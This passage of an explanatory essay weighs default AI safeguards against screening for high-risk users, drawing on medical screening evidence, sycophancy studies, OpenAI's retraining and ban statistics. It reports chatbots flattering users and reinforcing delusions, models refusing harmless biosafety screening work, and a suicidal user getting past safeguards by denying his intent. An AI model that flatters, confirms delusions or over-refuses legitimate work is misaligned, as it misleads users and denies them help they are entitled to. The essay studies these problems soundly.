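The last row is the closest to ordinary use and has the smallest effects. On the study's seven-point scales, flattery raised people's belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had used the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the flattering one.

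Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held after they controlled for participants' demographics, personalities and attitudes to AI, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. That favours a population strategy, since a programme for vulnerable users would leave out most of the people affected. But the participants were all Americans who spoke fluent English, and each had only one encounter with the AI. The main results also concern what people intended to do, and the researchers did not check whether participants later apologised.

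### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether a chatbot does harm depends on what the user would otherwise have done. The 49% figure compares models with anonymous strangers and advice columnists. Most people would take a quarrel to a spouse or a friend, who may flatter them as much as a chatbot would, or more. In one of the experiments, the critical chatbot also had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would otherwise have consulted an adviser like that.

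Tappin finds the same difficulty in research on loneliness. In one experiment, people who spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, felt less lonely afterwards, by about as much as people who talked to a stranger online. People who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not feel less lonely. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with an evening among friends.

This is a strong objection to any claim that chatbots make people worse off overall. It matters less to a developer choosing a default, because the realistic alternative to a flattering model is a less flattering one, and Tappin accepts that the study was well designed to compare the two. But retraining would probably change people less than the experiments suggest, because a realistic model would fall somewhere between the two versions tested. No company would release a model instructed to condemn its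 users, and Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as agreement. Tappin's question also matters if a less flattering model drives users away, since some would turn to a sensible friend and others to a laxer chatbot.

### Why users prefer the harmful version

Participants preferred the model that distorted their judgement. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and placed more trust in the model that gave them. In two of the three experiments, they rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. Claude users also gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or decisions.

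Rose's problem of weak motivation takes another form here, because users notice a loss and not just a small benefit. When a chatbot becomes less agreeable, its users lose something pleasant right away, while the benefit may be a friendship that survives a quarrel, which they would never think to credit to a software update. The discouraged doctors Rose described still wanted their patients to quit smoking, but a developer that reduces flattery may see its ratings fall, so it can have a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

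Users object to flattery when it is blatant. According to Axios, OpenAI withdrew the April update after users complained, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for lavish praise. Complaints may therefore correct the most blatant flattery but leave the milder kind that people enjoy. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will fix this, and suggest that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before release. If the audits applied to every developer, none would lose users by being the only one to reduce flattery. Bernstein made a similar argument about companion bots.

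### The October 2025 retraining

Six months after the rollback, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, measured how often the model fell short, checked the guides with outside experts, retrained the model, and measured again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers or rating the model's answers. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained model replies that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, and suggests talking to a friend or a professional.

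An undesired response here is one that does not fully meet OpenAI's guides.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses in real traffic, against the August 2025 GPT-5 | Fall judged by clinicians on hard cases, against GPT-4o | Automated test on hard cases: share of good responses, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
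| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The reductions of 65 to 80% and of 39 to 52% were measured from different starting points and by different judges, so the gap between them does not show that the clinicians were stricter. OpenAI chose the hard cases because they were likely to draw bad answers, so the last column is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

Clinicians who rated the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the clinicians' agreement was real but limited.

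These figures measure responses, not users' health. If undesired responses caused all the harm, the retraining would count as a 65% cut in risk under the break-even rule, and hardly any programme for high-risk users could match it. But people have crises for many reasons. If a chatbot's bad answers were decisive in one in ten of its users' crises, and 65% fewer bad answers meant 65% fewer of those crises, the retraining would prevent 6.5% of all crises among its users. The one in ten is only an illustration, and the true share is unknown.

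OpenAI reported no figure for the effect on other users' conversations. It estimates that well under 1% of weekly users show signs of any one of these problems, so a more cautious manner would mostly affect people who are not in danger.

### Newer results

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports another change, aimed at danger that becomes clear only gradually. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% where the user might hurt someone else. A 50% improvement could raise the rate of safe responses from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%, so these figures do not show how many unsafe responses remained.

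The May 2026 update also introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that the system consults when it detects a serious risk. With these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm and by 52% on harm to others. Most users would never have such a note, so the summaries are partly a high-risk measure within a safeguard that applies by default. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries, which suggests that this safeguard has very little downside for ordinary users.

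The best independent check comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users in crisis. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never encouraged suicide.

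Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated a user's situation as a practical task. Some models would still help with a farewell note, or with a story about suicide whose details suggested that the writer was describing themselves. A default that prevented this completely would start to deny help to ordinary users, such as novelists and grieving relatives.

Transluce also compared consumer chatbots with the same models as provided to software developers, without the app. The chatbots showed banners with crisis resources but were not generally safer otherwise. Most of their safety therefore seems to come from training the model, and little from the app.

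Developers have a lot of room to choose how safe a default is. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, which avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. The gap between the best and worst model was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding harm and 15.9 for being helpful. The gap in avoiding harm would probably be narrower if it came only from the limits of the technology.

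Most of these tests focus on emergencies, the tail of Rose's curve. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that more than 80 mental health experts helped develop. It also covers everyday stress and difficult relationships. A developer needs such measurements to know whether it has shifted the whole curve.

### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also filter the training documents before training begins, removing those that cover subjects the model should not learn in detail, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Because the finished model has learned less about these subjects, it gives every user who asks about them an incomplete or mistaken answer, without a refusal or delay.

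Filtering the training data also withholds information from people with good reasons to ask, such as medical students and vaccine researchers, and a filter that discards too much would weaken the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Filtering suits misuse that depends on rare technical knowledge. It could do little about sycophancy, which is a way of responding rather than a body of facts, and which later training can strengthen, as happened in April 2025.

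### Checking every request

A classifier inspects exchanges between users and the model without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system with two stages. The first stage checks every exchange with a test that takes little computation and uses the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing the exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second, more powerful classifier. Hospitals often screen patients in the same order, with a cheap test for everyone and an expensive one for those who test positive.

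*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier system added 23% to computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. The new two-stage system adds about 1%, too little for most users to notice in price or waiting time, and refuses 0.05% of traffic. Someone who sends ten requests a day would get about 14 refusals a year under the old system and about two under the new one, and some of those refusals would presumably be correct.

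In that calculation, refusals are spread evenly, but in practice they fall mostly on people whose work resembles dangerous activity. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which AI models were asked to screen 200 biological sequences, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless. Some models often declined, even though the screening was safety work.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
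|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Opus 4.8 told the two groups apart better than Sonnet 5 but still refused almost one in five harmless sequences. The results do not show whether the refusals came from the model's training or from a classifier. In either case, biologists could be refused far more often than most people.

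A default safeguard against misuse can benefit everyone slightly while placing most of its burden on a few users. An average refusal rate does not show this imbalance. Verified access, in which users prove who they are in exchange for fewer refusals, is one way to reduce that burden.

### Reminders and notices

Break reminders need only a timer. In 2025 OpenAI added gentle prompts to rest during long ChatGPT sessions, but its report gives no evidence of their effect. The prompts take a few seconds and cause some irritation. They might help people who have lost track of time, but someone absorbed in a delusion may be the least likely to take the advice.

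The evidence on disclosures is stronger, but it is discouraging. In their second experiment, Cheng and colleagues showed participants replies written by an AI, telling some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The AI label lowered people's trust in the reply and their opinion of its quality, but flattery changed their judgement just as much.

Their first experiment tested a different remedy by giving people the same advice in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were right or how willing they were to make amends. Making a chatbot blander would therefore remove something users like without protecting them from flattery.

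These results concern a single exchange between strangers. A law that requires companion bots to announce that they are not human is also meant to keep users from believing that they are talking to a person, and the experiment did not test whether such notices do that. Luc LaFreniere, a psychologist quoted by Axios, thinks that reminders that a bot is not human break the sense of empathy that benefits people. Cheng and colleagues suggest that warnings specifically about flattery might work better, as some warnings about misinformation do, but they did not test this.

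### The clofibrate trial

Rose's caution about adding something new rested partly on the trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug. Men stayed in the trial for an average of 5.3 years and were followed for an average of 9.6 years. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) reported 25% more deaths among the treated men than among comparable men in the control group. The excess appeared in all three centres and was spread over heart disease, stroke, cancer and other illnesses. The investigators could not explain it. They considered a long-term toxic effect, some consequence of reducing the body's cholesterol and, as a remote possibility, chance.

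*WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1984) reports another four years of follow-up, with no further excess deaths among the treated men. Over the whole period, 70 more men died in the treated group than in the control group, a difference of 11%.

Lowering cholesterol did not save lives in this trial, and cholesterol was only a stand-in for what the doctors cared about. The share of undesired responses is also a stand-in, so even a 65% fall in it is not enough to show whether users are better off. An answer that stops confirming a delusion is very probably an improvement, and the trial is not evidence that OpenAI's retraining hurt anyone.

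Few AI safeguards fit neatly on one side of Rose's distinction between removing an exposure and adding a protection. The April rollback came close to pure removal, because OpenAI withdrew a change it had made days before. The October retraining removed some behaviors, such as agreeing with delusions, and added others, such as offering calming exercises and advising users to call someone. Safety summaries add a protection, but their notes about users can be wrong. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an error could make the model treat a crime novelist as a threat.

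A developer can look for such side effects more easily than the clofibrate investigators could. OpenAI already gives candidate updates to a small number of users first and compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. With users' consent, it could follow similar groups for months and ask about their sleep, relationships and state of mind. Velez and colleagues kept thousands of people in a randomised chatbot trial for eight weeks, so the method is practical. Detecting rare outcomes such as suicide would take far larger groups, but the method could show whether a safeguard made ordinary users lonelier or more anxious.

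### How long a default lasts

A default lasts only as long as the model version it belongs to. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and the one in April 2025 disrupted a balance from earlier training. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, a newer model, gave good answers in only 27% of OpenAI's hard cases on psychosis and mania before the October retraining. Developers can reuse the guides and the tests, but they have to train and check each new model.

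Permanent tests can make the protection last longer. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to including sycophancy in its launch checks and to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even if users liked the new version. The protection then lapses only if someone decides to accept a worse result, as with a price floor that rises automatically with inflation. However, the commitment is voluntary, and the company could drop it if a rival's more agreeable chatbot starts to win users.

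Not everyone gets the latest version. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* describes a test of two paid versions of ChatGPT and the free one on 79 prompts that imitated symptoms of psychosis. The free version, which is the most widely accessible, did worst. If a company's best safeguards arrive first in its paid products, a measure that looks universal protects paying users first, and a lower average rate of bad answers may hide the gap between them and free users.

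Defaults are least durable in models whose weights anyone can download. The developer's classifiers and reminders run on its own computers, so they are not included with the weights. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further to remove behaviour the developer taught it. Filtering the training data is probably the most durable safeguard for these models, because removing a learned refusal does not give the model knowledge it never had.

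## Finding the high-risk few: what screening can and cannot do

Unlike a default safeguard, an account-level measure works only if the company first finds the right accounts. This usually means running a classifier over conversations and flagging users whose messages look dangerous. Doctors have long screened apparently healthy people for hidden disease in much the same way. Their experience is a useful guide because randomised trials have tracked deaths in some screening programmes for decades.

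### How often a flag is right

A screening test's sensitivity is the share of cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. The chance that a flagged person really is a case is the test's positive predictive value, which also depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the condition is among everyone tested.

Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The test flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 99 (1%) of the 9,900 healthy people. So 90 of the 189 flags, or 48%, are correct. If only 10 people in 10,000 had the disease, the same test would flag 9 of them and about 100 healthy people, so only 8% of its flags would be correct.

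The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The two terms in the square brackets are the correct flags and the false flags. When a condition is rare, almost everyone is a non-case, so even a small error rate among non-cases produces many false flags. Most flags are correct only if that error rate is below the base rate (strictly, slightly further below, because the test also misses some true cases).

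When OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some users twice. The table applies them to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had then, and adds a hypothetical danger that affects one user in a million. The table's accuracy figures, including the test's 90% sensitivity, are assumptions and probably generous.

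| Danger | True cases | Correctly flagged | Falsely flagged at 99% specificity | Flags that are right at 99% | Flags that are right at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning (0.15%) | 1,200,000 | 1,080,000 | about 8 million | 12% | 57% |
| Psychosis or mania (0.07%) | 560,000 | 504,000 | about 8 million | 6% | 39% |
| One user in a million | 800 | 720 | about 8 million | 0.009% | 0.09% |

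The number of false flags is almost the same in every row, because it depends on the hundreds of millions of people who are not in danger. With the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, every count would be 50% higher, but the same percentage of flags would be correct.

OpenAI makes the same comparison with medicine, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With 90% sensitivity, the test would need a specificity above 99.99% for most of its flags to be correct. OpenAI therefore accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the conversations it is looking for.

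A company can usually raise a screening test's specificity by setting a stricter threshold, but the test then misses more true cases. If raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% cut sensitivity from 90% to 50%, about 43% of flags for suicidal planning would be correct, and the test would miss 600,000 people in crisis each week.

The base rates are uncertain too, because OpenAI needed a test to estimate them. If its method wrongly counted 0.1% of users as showing signs of suicidal planning, those errors would make up two-thirds of its 0.15% estimate. The true rate could also be higher, since some people in crisis never say anything explicit. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably.

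False flags also accumulate. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week is screened 52 times a year. If the results were independent, an ordinary user would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year at 99% specificity, and a 5% chance at 99.9%. In practice, false flags, like mistaken refusals, would probably fall mostly on the same people, such as nurses and crime writers.

### Testing twice

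One remedy is to test flagged users again. Suppose a second test is as accurate as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. Of the 1.08 million people correctly flagged for suicidal planning, it confirms 972,000. Of the 8 million falsely flagged, it flags 1% again, or about 80,000. The share of flags that are correct rises from 12% to about 92%. But the two tests together miss 19% of the people in crisis, compared with 10% for one test.

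Real tests are seldom independent. A classifier might wrongly flag a nurse who asks about overdoses, a novelist writing a suicidal character, or someone quoting a bleak song. A second classifier given the same words and trained on similar examples will probably wrongly flag many of the same people. If the second test is certain to repeat the mistake for a tenth of those wrongly flagged, and is independent for the rest, only 53% of the people flagged twice are true cases. If it is certain to repeat the mistake for half of them, the share falls to 19%.

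A second test is more useful if it draws on different information from the first. For example, a chatbot could ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), in which a trained member of the public asks this kind of question and then guides the person towards help. A novelist mistaken for someone at risk can clear up the misunderstanding in one sentence, but a person in danger can give a false answer. The primer cites the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was suicidal and got past a chatbot's safeguards by denying it.

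People could also review the flags, but at 99% specificity, the single test for suicidal planning produces about 9 million a week. If each review took five minutes, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

### The men who had the heart attacks

The British heart disease project that Rose cited is a real example of how the base rate affects a test. In a 1984 paper, *How well can we predict coronary heart disease?*, Heller, Chinn, Rose and colleagues followed 8,147 middle-aged male workers in British industry for an average of 5.3 years. They scored each man's risk from his age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. They separated the men with early signs of heart disease, such as chest pain or an abnormal heart tracing, from those without, and treated the top 15% of each group as high-risk. Their counts divide the men into four groups.

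| Early signs of heart disease? | Risk score | Share of men | Share of heart attacks | Had a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Top 15% | 2% | 12% | 22% |
| Yes | Lower | 14% | 29% | 9% |
| No | Top 15% | 13% | 20% | 7% |
| No | Lower | 71% | 39% | 2% |

Rose used the group in the top row to show the limits of the high-risk strategy. These men had neither early signs nor a high score, and their individual risk was the lowest of any group, yet together they had the most heart attacks.

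The risk score was about equally accurate for men with and without early signs. It flagged 29% of the future heart attacks among men with early signs and 34% among men without, and it wrongly flagged 13 to 14% of the other men in both groups. But 22% of the flagged men with early signs went on to have a heart attack, compared with only 7% of the flagged men without early signs, because heart attacks were more than three times as common among men with early signs.

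AI companies could apply a test only where danger is already more common. A test for suicidal planning would produce far fewer false flags if it ran only on conversations that mentioned suicide or despair. It would then miss people who never mentioned either, just as a programme for men with early signs would have missed 59% of the heart attacks in Heller and colleagues' study.

### When clinics checked everyone

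A test that predicts poorly could still be worthwhile if the help that followed were effective. Jørgensen, Jacobsen and colleagues tested this in the Inter99 trial in suburban Copenhagen (*Effect of screening and lifestyle counselling on incidence of ischaemic heart disease*, 2014). They invited 11,629 people aged 30 to 60 for a health check and compared them with 47,987 people who were not invited and did not know about the trial. Staff measured each participant's risk of heart disease and gave personal advice on smoking, diet, alcohol and exercise, up to four times in five years. They classed 60% of participants as high-risk and also offered most of them six group sessions.

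After ten years, the screening had made no detectable difference to heart disease. The rate in the invited group was 1.03 times that in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.13), and the death rates were the same. After five years, many participants were smoking less, eating better and binge drinking less. But of those invited, only 52% came to the first check and only 11% went to the group sessions. The researchers note that people who stay away or drop out of such programmes tend to be poorer and have less healthy habits, so they might have gained the most.

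Like Rose, Jørgensen and colleagues think that few people can keep living differently from everyone around them. They contrast their result with smoke-free laws, which other studies have linked to quick falls in heart disease. Their trial mainly tested advice and left drug treatment to family doctors. However, an earlier trial, with about 10,000 men in each group, included drugs for high blood pressure and cholesterol and also found no effect.

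Cochrane's *General health checks for reducing illness and mortality* combined 17 trials of checks that looked for several diseases or risk factors at once. In the 11 trials that reported deaths, 21,535 of 233,298 people died, and the risk of dying was the same whether or not people were invited to a check (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03). The review suggests this may be because family doctors already spot many high-risk patients who come to see them about something else, and because the people at highest risk may not attend the checks.

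Poor attendance is less of a problem in screening AI users, because a classifier can check every conversation without inviting anyone. But many of the users it flags will probably not call a helpline, just as few smokers call a quitline.

The other explanation probably does carry over to AI. If a model already responds well whenever someone seems distressed, a separate system for flagging users has less to add. A company that improves its model's default responses should therefore expect flagging to prevent less harm than before.

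### Prostate cancer: fewer deaths and unnecessary treatment

Screening for some cancers saves lives. Roobol, de Vos and Mansson (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, report 23 years of follow-up in a trial of 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries. Repeated blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate, reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 13%. The absolute reduction was 0.22 percentage points, or one death prevented for every 456 men invited. The benefit grew with time, as the trial had prevented one death for every 628 men invited at 16 years.

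Screening also caused harm through overdiagnosis. It increased diagnoses by 30%, and some of the extra men had cancers that would never have troubled them. An overdiagnosed man has the disease, so his result is not a false positive, but he gains nothing from finding out. The UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026) predicts that at age 60 about half of the cancers found by screening would be overdiagnosed. Six years after surgery or radiotherapy, 36 to 50% of men have erection problems and 5 to 13% cannot control their bladder.

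The PSA test is also often wrong in the ordinary sense. About 72% of men with a raised result do not have prostate cancer, and up to 15% of men who do have it get a normal result. Doctors follow a raised PSA with an MRI scan and then, if necessary, a biopsy. These tests examine different things, so their errors are more independent than those of two classifiers reading the same conversation. They can rule out cancer in most men who do not have it, but they often cannot show which cancers will turn out to be dangerous.

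The UK National Screening Committee advised against screening all men for prostate cancer. Its *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026) record that it recommended a PSA test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful BRCA2 variant and a family history of certain cancers. It had planned to include men with BRCA1 variants, but decided that their risk was too low for the benefits to outweigh the harms. It judged the balance uncertain for Black men, who have a higher lifetime risk. Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends prostate cancer screening for men with a BRCA2 gene* (2026) reports that the government has accepted the recommendation and expects to start the programme in England in 2027.

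The same blood test was worth offering only to a small group, because cancers in that group are more common and grow faster. An AI company might similarly reserve its more intrusive checks for users who have already given strong reason for concern, such as by describing a specific plan.

Overdiagnosis has an equivalent in AI screening. A classifier may correctly detect suicidal thoughts that would have passed without help, or a violent threat from someone who would never have acted on it. More accurate classification would not remove these cases, because the text was already classified correctly.

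### Predicting suicide

Detecting suicidal thoughts is easier than predicting who will die by suicide. Psychiatrists have tried to predict suicide for decades, among patients at far higher risk than ordinary chatbot users. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2017) combined 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scores that had labelled some patients "high risk". Only 5.5% of the patients with that label died by suicide during the studies, which lasted from a few months to more than ten years.

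The positive predictive value for self-harm looked better, at 26.3%, but much of the improvement came from weaker studies. In the high-quality studies, 16.1% of patients labelled high-risk went on to harm themselves again or die by suicide. An earlier review had found a similar rate, about 16.3%, among all patients treated for self-harm, so the label seemed to add almost no information.

Carter and colleagues use an example from the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny to explain why it is so hard to identify the few people at high risk. Pokorny imagined a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, given to psychiatric inpatients whose suicide rate was 500 per 100,000 a year. Only 33% of the patients it flagged would die by suicide. With a more realistic 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 2% would.

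Machine learning has not solved the problem of false positives. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviewed 53 studies published up to April 2025. The algorithms had a sensitivity of 45 to 82% and a specificity of 91 to 95%. Their positive predictive value was 6 to 17% in the groups studied, but about 0.1% in populations where suicide or self-harm is rare, which are a better comparison for the users of a general chatbot. Newer language models may judge distress from a conversation better than these algorithms could from their data, but the low base rate would still limit their positive predictive value.

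Saltz and Leibowicz report that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable predictors of suicide, but most AI systems have no access to a user's medical history. Risk can also rise and fall within a single conversation. Someone labeled "low-risk" may act on suicidal thoughts soon afterwards, and a "high-risk" label may lead to harm in the mental health system for someone who is no longer in acute distress.

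American suicide prevention bodies have strongly endorsed identifying patients at risk in the near future, but Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines, tells staff to assess what each patient needs and not to use risk scales to predict suicide. Carter and colleagues also favour treatments that do not depend on a risk label, and reducing changeable risk factors.

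Training a model to respond well to anyone in distress, as OpenAI did in October 2025, is closer to the British approach and can also help people who would never have harmed themselves.

### Conditions for worthwhile screening

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten conditions for screening, written by J. M. G. Wilson, a British health official, and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Health services still use versions of the list. The table shortens the conditions and applies them to two kinds of AI user. No health or AI body has officially applied the list this way, so the judgements in the table are inferences.

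| Condition | Users in a suicidal crisis | Users planning a mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is important | Yes | Yes |
| It has a detectable early stage, and its course is understood | Partly, because many people describe their thoughts but risk changes quickly | Only if the attacker discusses the plan, and there are few past cases to learn from |
| There is a suitable test | About 1 flag in 8 is right at 99% specificity | About 1 flag in 1,100 is right at 99.9% specificity, if one user in a million is an attacker |
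| People find the test acceptable | Uncertain, since some would hide their thoughts | Attackers would try to avoid it |
| There is an effective treatment, and somewhere to get it | Yes in good clinics, but many people lack access | Refusing the request may help, but the attacker can look elsewhere |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No, because companies respond differently | No common policy |
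| The cost is reasonable, and testing continues over time | Automated testing is cheap and continuous, but human review is expensive | The same |

For Jørgensen and colleagues, the most important requirement is that screening reduces illness and death in the population offered it. Heart disease is serious and has a valid test, but the health checks still failed to meet this requirement. No randomised trial seems to have tested whether flagging chatbot users reduces suicide or violence.

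### What happens after a flag, and what a mistake costs

Effective help exists for suicidal people. Saltz and Leibowicz describe dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to bear distress and manage emotions, as one of the best-supported treatments for suicide attempts and self-harm. Clinicians also work with patients to write safety plans that list warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and set out how to keep lethal means out of reach. Giving someone a phone number does not replace such a plan. One study found that adolescents with depression and anxiety did better when a professional introduced them directly to the next service than when they got an electronic referral.

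Chatbots mostly offer a crisis line's phone number. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users directly to human help. Correctly flagging a user might therefore lead to little effective help. But by some estimates, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, so even a weak link to care could reach people whom clinics would not.

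The harm from a false flag depends on what the company does next. The first harm is the loss of privacy. A classifier has to process everyone's conversations to find the few high-risk ones, and if people review the flags, they will read the private conversations of millions of users who were never in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots generally lack protections equivalent to American medical privacy law, and that users often don't know how long companies keep their messages or whether those messages are used to train models.

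Losing access can also harm users, especially those correctly flagged. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot may in effect abandon a person in crisis by cutting off the conversation. A user who was never in danger could lose work or feel insulted by the accusation.

Police contact is probably the most serious harm that screening can cause. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear a police visit or involuntary psychiatric detention, and members of some minority groups face a higher risk of violence from officers. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but might refer imminent threats to other people after human review. If users thought a flag could lead to a police visit, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, and screening would identify fewer of the people it was meant to find.

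The positive predictive value gives a rough way to weigh these burdens against the benefits. At 12%, there are about 7.4 false flags for every correct one, so an action is worthwhile only if its average benefit to a person in crisis is more than 7.4 times its average burden on someone wrongly flagged. A kind question or a line about where to find help easily meets this test, because it takes an ordinary user a few seconds. A police visit probably doesn't. It might save the life of a person in crisis, but it could also frighten or injure them, and about seven other households would be visited needlessly for each correct visit.

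If one user in a million is an attacker, screening with 99.9% specificity produces about 1,100 false flags for every correct one. Closing every flagged account would be hard to justify unless the attack could kill many people. Refusing the dangerous request harms an innocent user far less than closing their account.

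## Acting on high-risk accounts: bans, verified access and crisis support

When a company decides that a user is a danger to others or at risk themselves, it can close the account, change what the model will do for that person, or try to connect them with help. OpenAI and Anthropic do all three. Both publish some figures on how often they act, but hardly any on whether doing so prevented harm.

### From a flag to a ban

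OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to ban a user. Classifiers and other automated systems check what users write and how they behave for signs of a violation. Trained staff then read the flagged messages alongside the rest of the conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or decide that the user has committed a bannable offence. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once, close the user's other accounts and prevent the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.

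Detection works best when a company knows exactly what it is looking for. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. In the first half of 2026, such matches accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for these cases. These matches should rarely be wrong. Bans for planning violence or writing malware depend much more on judging what the user meant.

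Mistaken bans can harm users. On 8 November 2026 many people reported that their ChatGPT accounts had stopped working without warning, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网. Some were paying $200 a month, and some lost access to years of chats and work files. OpenAI's support account explained how to appeal but did not say why the accounts were banned or how many there were. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, collected users' reports, in which people who had shared or resold access seemed to be the worst hit, though others said nobody else had used their accounts. It also described the case of a security researcher whom OpenAI had banned for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). OpenAI apologised and restored the account 11 days later. All this comes from users'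 own posts, so it doesn't show how many of the bans were mistaken.

### Counting bans

Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly counts of banned accounts, appeals and reversed bans on its Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
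| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The eightfold rise in the last row is not necessarily an eightfold rise in misuse, because the total covers more than misuse. Anthropic's reports of the late 2024 figure (Anthropic, 2025) and of the 690,000 that followed (Anthropic, 2025) described only bans for breaking its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. Its next report (Anthropic, 2026) also included breaches of its terms of service and of its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people may use Claude. The figure of 11.4 million has the same broader description and no breakdown, so someone who tried to build ransomware and someone who signed up from an unsupported country could each count as one ban.

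The change of wording can't explain the latest jump, though, because the last two reports use the same wording. The number of users grew over the period, and Anthropic may also have become better at spotting accounts that people open in bulk. Either could explain the jump without users having become more dangerous.

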